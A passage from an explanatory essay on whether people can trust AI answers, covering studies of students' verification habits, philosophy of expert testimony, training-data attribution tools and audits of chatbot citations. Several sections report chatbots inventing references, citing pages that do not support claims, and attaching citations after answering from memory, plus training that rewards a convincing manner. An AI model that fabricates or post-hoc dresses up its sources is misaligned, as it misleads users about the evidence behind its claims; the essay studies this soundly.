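| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

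Both groups that used Althea did best at first, but on new claims they did no better than people who had read unrelated news. Even on claims that Althea had helped them judge, their accuracy fell from about 85% to 58%. Churina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between answering correctly now and learning how to check claims.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger. The researchers randomly assigned people to Althea's verdict, guided exploration or unrelated news, so the comparison between those groups is sound. They added the own-search group later, without random assignment, and only 45.8% of that group returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. The people who returned may simply have been better at the task. Churina and colleagues say the group stays ahead even under a worst-case adjustment for the dropouts, but the adjustment doesn't account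 for other differences between groups recruited at different times. A lead of about 16 points would also be surprisingly large for one short session without a teacher. In the German trial of lateral reading, trained participants had no measurable advantage after two weeks.

The study also doesn't show that Althea made anyone worse at checking, since its users matched the news group on new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, gives more reason for concern. Participants discussed news items with a persuasive AI over a month, and 67 of the 105 recruited finished. They were much more accurate with the AI's help, but their accuracy without it fell steadily over the four weeks, mainly because they became worse at spotting fake items.

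These results are evidence against the idea that people will pick up checking skills just by watching an AI do it. They are weaker evidence against Caulfield's exercise, in which students leave the AI, open the study and argue about it with classmates. The typical session with Althea lasted 14 minutes, whereas Caulfield says the best SIFT courses involve about seven hours of teaching with a lot of practice.

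Even if an AI is always available, people need some skill of their own at checking claims to notice when it is wrong. Measuring how often participants rejected Althea's mistakes would test calibrated trust more directly, but Churina and colleagues did not do this.

### What students do unprompted

Few students seem to check chatbots' answers of their own accord. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 messages from a year of ChatGPT conversations by 36 undergraduates at an American university. They identified five patterns of use, and questioning or verifying answers was the rarest, appearing in the conversations of only seven students. The phrase "are you sure" appeared six times, while "Group of answer choices", which is included when a student pastes in a multiple-choice question, appeared 1,391 times.

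Some students did check carefully. One corrected ChatGPT's equation for a chemical engineering problem after noticing that it left out density. Another paused several times during a long conversation about geology to ask whether an answer was right. But asking "are you sure" did badly in Caulfield's test, so even students who question a chatbot may not do it effectively.

Other students just ended the session. One who was looking for recent young-adult novels received a detailed synopsis of a nonexistent book, *Floodlight*. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a tacit form of calibration. They may be right, but the chat record would look the same if the student had believed the answer and gone to look for the book.

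The logs can similarly miss lateral reading. A student who checked an answer in a textbook or on Google may have left no sign of it in ChatGPT, so seven out of 36 is probably an underestimate. The conversations are also old, since the researchers labelled them in July 2024, and all come from one university.

The students sometimes questioned what ChatGPT told them, but not how it had produced the answer. None of them asked which version they were using or whether it could search the web. A student who doesn't know whether an answer came from a search can't tell whether there is a source document to track down.

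## What is lost when an answer has no author and no traceable origin?

If a chatbot answers from training alone, a student can't trace the answer to a document. She can still search for another source that supports the claim, but she can't judge the claim by where it came from, which is often how people decide whether something needs checking.

According to *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026), a scholarly citation lets readers verify a claim, credits the people who did the work, and shows where the information came from. A page that a student finds after getting an AI's answer may verify the claim, but it can't show where the answer came from or who deserves credit for it, because the model may never have been trained on that page.

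### How training removes the source

Suppose one of the documents used to train a model gives the height of a mountain. The training program compares the model's prediction of each fragment with the fragment that actually follows. For each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, it works out how a slight change would affect the error. It then adjusts all the weights a little:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

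The gradient lists those effects, one for each weight. The program then processes other documents, which change the same weights again, and it doesn't record which document caused which change. The finished weights are the starting values plus the sum of all the adjustments, and nobody can recover the individual adjustments from the total.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct on 3.2 billion documents. The model has about 32 billion weights, roughly ten times the number of documents, and the documents all share them. Silvello describes training data as "lost to citation" once a model has absorbed it.

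The model generates each answer anew, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different wording. Models memorise some passages word for word, but nothing attached to them identifies the source document. Asking the chatbot for the source of a fact doesn't solve the problem, because it generates the reference in the same way as the answer, and Garner warns that the result may be misleading.

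### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

People had trouble judging experts long before AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
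- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

The alternative is to settle the question oneself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, agrees that this is unpromising for someone without the experts' training. So it matters how much of Goldman's evidence is still available when the "expert" is a chatbot.

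A chatbot will supply arguments for almost any answer, and users can check some of them. Goldman calls a listener's justification direct when listeners can see for themselves that the premises are true and support the conclusion. It then hardly matters who wrote the argument. For example, if a chatbot shows how it converted a recipe from cups to grams, the cook can repeat the calculation.

On specialist subjects, listeners usually have to judge indirectly, by how well an expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest mastery, though Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without mastering the subject. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly on every subject, so their manner is almost no guide to what they know. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who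 argues that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it. Similarly, training chatbots on people's ratings can reward a convincing manner as well as accuracy.

Chatbots also remove clues that the web provides about how a text was made. A forum post full of typing errors, a hospital leaflet and a journal article look different, but a model trained on all three may present what it learned from each in the same tidy paragraphs. Garner worries that this polish lets ideas spread before anyone has examined them. Losing surface clues isn't entirely bad, though, since they misled some of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study. A user who realises that the look of an answer reveals nothing may be more willing to check elsewhere.

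Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Adding a thousand followers adds no evidence. He shows this with Bayes' rule, under which the odds that a claim H is true should rise by the likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If experts X and Y both believe H, the ratio is

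[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. When X accepts a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of four, so a claim that was 50% likely becomes 80% likely. If Y is equally reliable, investigates separately and also accepts the claim, the odds rise by another factor of four and the claim becomes 94% likely. If Y just repeats X, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the claim stays at 80%.

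A chatbot's answer may reflect thousands of pages, but the user can't see whether their writers investigated separately or copied one another. The user can still consult human experts, as in lateral reading. A second chatbot may be a less useful check, because it may have learned from much of the same text.

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement, since established experts award it to people who have mastered what they consider fundamental. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are exam results and benchmark scores, which are evidence about the system but generalise less well. A doctor who passed a licensing exam has usually also worked on wards under senior colleagues, while a model's pass shows only that it can answer similar questions. Goldman also lets laypeople infer a person's expertise from that of their teachers, because someone trained by proven experts probably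 has similar knowledge. This inference is much weaker for a model that learned from both experts and cranks.

Interests and biases are often among the easier things for a layperson to discover about an expert. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that research sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for research sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows the sponsor can discount the conclusion. But a model trained on both kinds of research may blend them into one sentence, leaving the reader no sponsor to look up.

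*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, points out that developers conceal much of their training data, so users often can't learn what a chatbot was trained on. Garner adds that freely available text is mostly Western and in English. Users can still ask what the company stands to gain, and they also have to allow for the chatbot's sycophancy.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence. It isn't obvious how someone who can't answer a question could check an expert's answers, but Goldman points out that many questions become easy later. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose an engine problem can see whether the mechanic's repair worked.

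Past accuracy is the evidence about a source that is least lost with AI, and in one respect it is better than for human experts. Researchers can put 500 test questions to a chatbot and count the errors, which nobody can do with their doctor. However, a user rarely has such a count for the version they are using and the kind of question they are asking.

### Accountability and fixed texts

An expert who makes a public statement also risks something. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* quotes Goodwin, who calls the appeal to expert authority "a blackmail and bond transaction". On a natural reading, the bond is the expert's reputation, which she loses if she proves careless. That risk gives people a reason to trust her even when they can't follow her reasoning.

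Nobody vouches for a sentence that a chatbot generates. The company has a reputation to protect, but that reputation depends on how the system performs across millions of conversations, and no employee has read the sentence. When a newspaper prints a wrong dosage, pharmacists who read it can complain and get it corrected, but a wrong dosage in a chat reaches one person, who asked because they didn't know the right one. In practice, responsibility falls on whoever repeats the claim, as it did on the lawyers who cited nonexistent cases generated by a chatbot.

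A published source also gives people a fixed text to argue about. Two students who disagree about what a book says can open it at the same page. If each asks a chatbot instead, they may get different answers, and the company may later replace the model. Saving or sharing the conversation preserves the wording but not the evidence for it.

Citation guides have had to adapt to answers that have no author. The American Psychological Association (APA) and the Modern Language Association (MLA) each first issued guidance in 2023. The APA lists the company that made the AI as the author, while the MLA lists no author and uses a description of the prompt as the title. *The Chicago Manual of Style* treats a chat much like a private letter, which writers cite in a note and normally leave out of the bibliography.

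The three formats all record that a writer used a chatbot, but none of them leads to evidence for the claim. Garner therefore wants students to learn the difference between citing AI and disclosing its use, and to say whether, how and why they used it. Students have good reason to cite a chat when they write about the chatbot's behaviour, but to support a fact they need a source for it, plus a disclosure if AI helped to find that source.

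### Have people always depended on what they can't trace?

People hold many beliefs whose origins they couldn't reconstruct, so it may seem unfair to demand traceable sources from AI. A family doctor rarely cites anything, and many encyclopedia articles have no footnotes. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) defends this kind of reliance on others. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and thinks this belief is rational, though he has never examined the evidence. He argues that person B can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it.

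Even experts rely on one another in this way. Hardwig describes a physics article on short-lived particles that had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups analysed 2.5 million pictures. Many of the authors wouldn't know how a given number in their own article was reached. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

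This is a good reply to anyone who would reject an AI answer just because it has no source. But for Hardwig, the chain of trust has to end with someone who holds the evidence, and anyone who accepts a claim needs reason to believe that the person making it has carried out the necessary inquiry. The doctor who cites nothing has studied medicine, and the encyclopedia's editors chose someone to write the article. A patient can ask the doctor for her reasons or complain to the body that licensed her.

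When a chatbot answers from training alone, the user can't tell whether the claim traces back to anyone's inquiry. It may come from a careful measurement repeated on thousands of pages, or it may be an invention that no one has ever believed, and the two can look the same. A chatbot that answers from memory in two seconds carries out no inquiry itself, but AI agents that spend days checking a proof do, and they can leave a record of it.

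Users can still have reason to believe such an answer if the system that produced it has been right before. People trust a thermometer for this reason, without supposing that it conducts any inquiry. Goldman's definition of expertise fits this kind of trust better than Hardwig's because Goldman defines experts mainly by how many truths they hold in a field and how well they answer new questions in it, while Hardwig defines them by sustained inquiry. A chatbot could come close to meeting Goldman's standard in some subjects without meeting Hardwig's.

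Philosophers also disagree about whether an expert's word is evidence. Hardwig says that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert show only that the expert is well informed and are not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" but accepts that people depend on experts. If Almassi is right, the word of a system with a known error rate could presumably count as evidence too.

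An AI answer with no traceable origin can still have value, but the user depends much more on the system's track record to judge it. Readers who know nothing about a textbook's error rate can still consider its author and publisher, whereas chatbot users who don't know the system's error rate have little else to go on.

### Matching answers to training text

Some researchers are trying to rebuild the trail. OLMoTrace, the tool that Liu and colleagues built at the Allen Institute, searches a model's entire training data for passages that match its answer word for word. It works in five steps:

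1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which are mostly long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens (words or word fragments), it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
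5. It ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer.

When a model stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and listed documents that contained it, often with the original web page's address. A user could then judge those pages as they would any others. The search takes about four and a half seconds on average.

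Liu and colleagues warn that a training document containing the same words as an answer didn't necessarily cause that answer, and that users shouldn't treat the document as supporting evidence or a citation. Common falsehoods also match training text. When another language model rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82.

Exact matching also misses information that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match. Exact matching would have the same problem tracing a chatbot's explanation of a textbook's idea in its own words.

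### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence methods don't need matching words. They estimate how a model's answer would change if its developers removed one training document and trained it again. Retraining once for every document would be impossibly expensive, so researchers approximate the effect:

influence = (gradient for the answer) × (curvature correction) × (gradient for the document)

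Each gradient shows how the weights would have to change to make that text more or less likely. The document gets a high score if it pushed the weights in a direction that also made the answer more likely. The correction accounts for how sensitive the model's errors are to weight changes in different directions.

Influence methods are in theory closer to provenance than a word match, but they perform poorly on facts. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text, then trained them again without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and without many that mentioned only one. They then checked whether three influence methods could find the sentences that mattered for facts only the first model had learned. In one collection of texts, at best 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both halves,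 and in Wikipedia 26% did. Many of the others mentioned just one, including fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Another of their results suggests that some answers may have no particular source to find, even for someone who holds all the training data. Removing the sentences lowered the models' accuracy on well-documented facts by only 3.7 percentage points in the first collection, from 18.8%, and by 3.2 points in Wikipedia, from 20.5%. The models still got most of the answers they had got right before. They may have guessed from indirect clues, which would leave no particular source to find, or the filter may have missed some sentences. The proportions may differ in commercial models, which are far larger.

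The best-established facts may be the hardest to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents it had learned each one from. A leading method found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. Changing how the methods score individual words improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points in these tests, so the technique may get much better. But a keyword search had already done well because the invented names were distinctive.

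The results also depend on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their preferred claim about a document's influence. *DataDignity* (2026), which presents a tool for finding likely source documents, recommends treating a high score as a lead for a person to inspect, not as proof that the document caused the answer.

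Developers could instead make answers traceable from the start. *DebugLM* (2026) labels training data by source, and *Cite Pretrain* (2025) trains a model to name the documents that contain a fact. These methods would help only with models whose developers adopt them, and *Cite Pretrain* cautions that better provenance can expose private text. Silvello considers tracing training data realistic only for open models whose data is documented, which rules out the most popular chatbots.

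Companies more often rely on grounded answers, which can cite the retrieved documents. However, *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation came from the model's memory rather than from those documents.

### Signed files and signed answers

Content credentials record a file's history from its creation. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches a record of how the file was made, with a cryptographic signature that makes later tampering detectable. The record can be lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot.

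A credential can show that a photograph came from a particular camera, but not that its caption is true. Someone can use a genuine picture of one flood to illustrate a false story about another. A credential on a chatbot's answer could confirm which company's system wrote the text, which the user usually knows already. It wouldn't identify the documents behind the answer or make anyone responsible for its accuracy.

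Another solution is to have a person check the text and put their name to it. Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied this arrangement in *Verified, not generated*, using a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25 the lecturer for the second half used Google's NotebookLM, which writes from uploaded documents, to produce podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions. A teaching assistant whom the students knew checked everything against the course materials and corrected it. The students received the corrected versions labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". The first half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had any the year before.

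One exam covered both halves, with 50 marks for each. The clearest difference was in how many of the 85 students in each year scored below 30, the boundary for an upper second-class mark:

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half (no AI materials in either year) | 6 | 16 |
| Second half (verified AI materials in 2024/25) | 20 | 9 |

The share of low marks rose by 11.8 percentage points in the first half and fell by 12.9 in the second, a difference of 24.7 points. The average advantage was 2.34 marks, but most of it came from a decline in the first half. When Dang and Nguyen removed a few of the lowest scorers, the average advantage was no longer statistically significant, though the result for low marks persisted.

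Students may have moved revision time from the first half to the second, which would produce a similar pattern. The study also can't separate the effect of checking the materials from the effect of having new ones, because no group received unchecked materials. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge both problems. They argue that weaker students lack the knowledge to check AI output, so those students should benefit most when an expert checks it for them. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the study didn't test it.

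Interviews and feedback from 36 students show more directly how a signature can restore grounds for trust. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Students could judge her by several of Goldman's kinds of evidence, since they knew her position and had seen her teach, and she would have had to face them if the materials were wrong.

Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label didn't end students' scrutiny, but the students' comments are mixed. One said the label made him more critical. Another said she had been half-listening for mistakes until she learned of the check, after which she "relaxed and actually learned". Relaxing is reasonable if the checking is thorough, but students may not notice if the checking becomes careless. Dang and Nguyen therefore recommend keeping a record of what was checked, by whom and when. They didn't test whether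 students would catch an error the assistant had missed.

Producing and verifying the materials took only about two and a half hours over five weeks, or 1.8 minutes per student, and would have taken no longer for 300 students. But this depends on many people using the same text. If each student asked a chatbot a different question, every answer would need its own check, and a teaching assistant would have to be available whenever students asked, even at midnight.

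## Do the citations in AI answers restore the trail?

Grounded answers usually come with links, so a reader can open a document and judge it instead of relying only on the system's track record. But a link may not work, or may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer, and few people open the links to check.

### How a citation gets into an answer

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which 613 people donated. They also put the same 1,000 questions to a model from each company. An answer with citations takes five steps:

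1. The model decides whether to search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.
2. It turns the question into search queries. The donated conversations averaged 1.8 queries per question on Claude and 4.6 on Grok.
3. A search engine returns pages, on average 14 per question on DeepSeek and 43 on ChatGPT.
4. The model writes an answer, drawing on these pages and on what it learned in training.
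5. It cites a few of the pages. ChatGPT cited about 13% of those its searches returned.

Some systems write a marker such as "[2]" after each sentence as they produce the answer, while others add the markers later. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a system from the company Cohere that predicts which documents it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for producing grounded answers.) In both designs the model generates the markers just as it generates the words, so a marker doesn't prove that the page supports the sentence or that the model used the page.

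Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that honey can give infants botulism, which is true, and adds a link. The citation can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What the parent gets | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source doesn't exist | A link to a paediatrics article that nobody wrote | Open the link or search for the title |
| The source doesn't support the claim | A real article about honey and coughs that never mentions botulism | Read the relevant passage |
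| The answer didn't come from the source | A health agency's page that confirms the claim, but which the model added after writing from memory | The page can't reveal this |
| The source is poor | An anonymous forum post that repeats the claim | Investigate who wrote it |

The claim is true in every row. A bad citation is a reason to look for a better source, but a reader who rejects the claim because of it is underrelying on the AI.

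### Sources that don't exist

Models invent sources most often when they can't search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models without web access to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four bibliographic databases. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

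Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it answered, the rate was 21.3%. Even references to real papers often contained errors. Models tended to get the first author right and make up the co-authors. One model gave the exact title of a heart study with the identification number of an orthodontics paper. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses.

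The test was hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, Topaz and colleagues had already identified the missing reference as fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to name. The prompt also asked for a complete reference, which may have encouraged guessing.

Web search makes invented sources much rarer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no record of it. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which writes long reports. Amani and colleagues later applied similar categories to mostly newer systems and found that 1% to 2% of cited links were invented.

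Invented sources also seem to be getting rarer when chatbots answer without search, but the studies are hard to compare. In February 2025, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten references in each of five subjects (*Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, 2025). Of the 400 references, 39.8% were wrong or invented. Microsoft's Copilot invented all 50 of its own. In every subject, from mechanical design to French painting, it listed a 2013 article by "Green, M. L., & Brown, T. J." in volume 27, issue 4, pages 201–215 of some journal.

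That figure is close to the 35.3% for the 2026 models, but the chatbots had an easier task because they could choose famous textbooks. Only 12.9% of the books they listed were wrong or invented, compared with 78% of the journal articles. Topaz and colleagues provide better evidence of progress because they gave old and new models the same task.

Fabricated citations still turn up in AI answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), published in November, describes a case in which Google's NotebookLM cited an article that doesn't exist and gave it the identifier of an unrelated paper.

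Invented references have become more common in published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In computer science, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 a year later.

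If the models are improving, the most likely explanation is that far more researchers use them. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Authors, reviewers and editors all missed each invented reference, though any of them could have searched for the title.

Software can catch many of these errors. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether links open, and let them correct their answers. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. But a working link can still lead to the wrong page, and the reader loses a useful warning sign when the dead links disappear.

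### Sources that don't support the claim

When an AI system searches the web, it cites a real page that doesn't support its claim much more often than it invents a page. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions using SourceCheckup, which compares each statement with its cited source. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers weren't fully supported. Across all seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers weren't fully supported.

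An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that GPT-4 with search invented no links, yet nearly half of its answers also lacked full support. The newer model doesn't seem to have done much better.

The most recent figures come from Amani and colleagues, who used language models to compare each claim in an answer with the pages the system had found. The citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the platform. Some of the other claims were supported by a different citation in the same answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims matched a page the system had found but never cited. Roughly 15% to 20% had no support in any of the pages.

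These figures look worse than SourceCheckup's partly because they cover every claim, including those with no link beside them, so they don't show that citations have gotten worse. Given these figures, a reader who opens the nearest link and finds no support for a claim can't conclude that the claim is false, or even that the system had no source for it. Claims with support were somewhat more accurate. On ChatGPT, claims that matched the nearest citation averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.84 for those that matched no source.

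Answers about news have similar problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. Gemini's rate was 72%, and the others' were all below 25%. This category is broader than SourceCheckup's because it includes answers that attribute an incorrect claim to a broadcaster.

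AI answers improved somewhat during 2025. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in a BBC study that February to 37% on comparable questions in the EBU study. The EBU study's rate across all broadcasters was 45%.

Even quotation marks don't guarantee that the words are in the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that NotebookLM altered seven quotations in a test. A quotation in the same test was credited to an article but came from a referee's comment on it.

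### Sources the answer didn't use

A cited source can support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. Citation faithfulness means that the answer was based on the cited source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this faithfulness in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba.

Khan and Bhuyan gave the model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave essentially the same answer but now cited the passage about the television episode, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

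In three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases. In a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved in 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no more faithful, so training a model to be right doesn't necessarily teach it to cite what it used.

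Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but they measured how easily planting a few matching words can attract a citation. The true rate could be lower, because ordinary pages don't contain planted words, or higher, because a citation that doesn't move may still be one the model added after writing the answer. The rate may also differ in the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

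*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, which introduced this kind of test, found that a much larger Cohere model cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases. The difference isn't evidence of progress, because that study planted the whole statement instead of four words and counted the results differently.

An unfaithful citation hardly matters to someone checking a single claim. If the health agency's page confirms that honey is dangerous for infants, the parent has good evidence whether the model found the page before or after writing. Such a citation matters more to someone judging the system. A model that answers from memory and then looks for a supporting page can pass over pages that contradict its answer, and the links will make the answer look like the result of research. Even a careful reading of the cited page won't reveal this.

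### Poor sources and the CRAAP test

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) applies the CRAAP checklist to the references AI chatbots give. In July 2025 the two researchers put 30 questions to nine chatbots and collected 1,517 references. They scored each reference from 1 to 4 on currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, for a maximum total of 20.

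ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average, 15.48, and Hunyuan-TurboS, from the Chinese company Tencent, had the lowest, 11.65. The ranking for authority was quite different, with DeepSeek first at 3.27 out of 4 and Mistral's chatbot last at 2.36. One social media post in the study got full marks for currency and relevance but only 1 for authority, because its author had no credentials.

Ouyang and Narechania point out that CRAAP assumes the source exists, so they gave invented or inaccessible references the minimum score for accuracy and relevance, and scored the other three criteria from the details in the reference. An invented article with a recent date, a respected journal and a neutral title could therefore score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 out of 20, which is higher than Hunyuan-TurboS's average.

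A student who applies CRAAP to a list of references without opening them could make the same mistake, since a model can easily invent a date and a distinguished author. Students need to check that the source exists and supports the claim before they judge its quality. They can check both with the last move in SIFT, which is to trace a claim to its original context.

Poor sources are harder to sum up in one error rate, because a source can be good for one question and bad for another. A Reddit thread may be the best evidence on whether a mattress squeaks, but not on infant botulism. The available figures therefore measure which sites the systems use. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other models. According to Amani and colleagues, Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results on ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from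 Claude's. People who choose a chatbot are therefore also choosing which sources their answers draw on, usually without knowing it.

Even systems from the same company can cite differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that ten sites accounted for 97.4% of the English citations from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini when researchers used it through the developer interface. In ChatGPT, the top ten accounted for 52.0%. GPT-5.4-mini searched for only half of the requests and otherwise cited nothing. Audits that use developer interfaces, as many of these do, may therefore not describe what a student sees. The audits' measures also differ too much to show whether sources are getting better.

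### Who opens the links?

Very few people click on the sources in Google's AI summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
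| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences in the last two rows remained after the researchers accounted for the type of search and people's individual habits, but this doesn't show that the summaries caused them. The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers recorded at most three sources per summary and retrieved the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. A modest undercount wouldn't change the conclusion that clicking was rare, though many searches don't need checking.

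People describe their own habits differently. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Both figures could be right, since someone who clicks once a month can truthfully say they click through. But people may overstate how often they check, as the students in Brodsky and colleagues' trial did.

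Links can increase trust even if nobody opens them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

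Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could hover over a link to see its address, but they did so for only 9.77% of the answers that had citations. Those who checked random citations gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, which was not statistically different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. So a quick look apparently removed the trust that random citations added.

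People who checked citations also trusted the answers less in general. Checking may have made them doubtful, or doubtful people may have been more likely to check. Ding and colleagues measured how much people said they trusted the answers, not whether they relied on them, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong answers the citations led people to accept. Even the relevant citations were unfaithful, because the researchers' program found them by searching Google for the answer after ChatGPT had written it.

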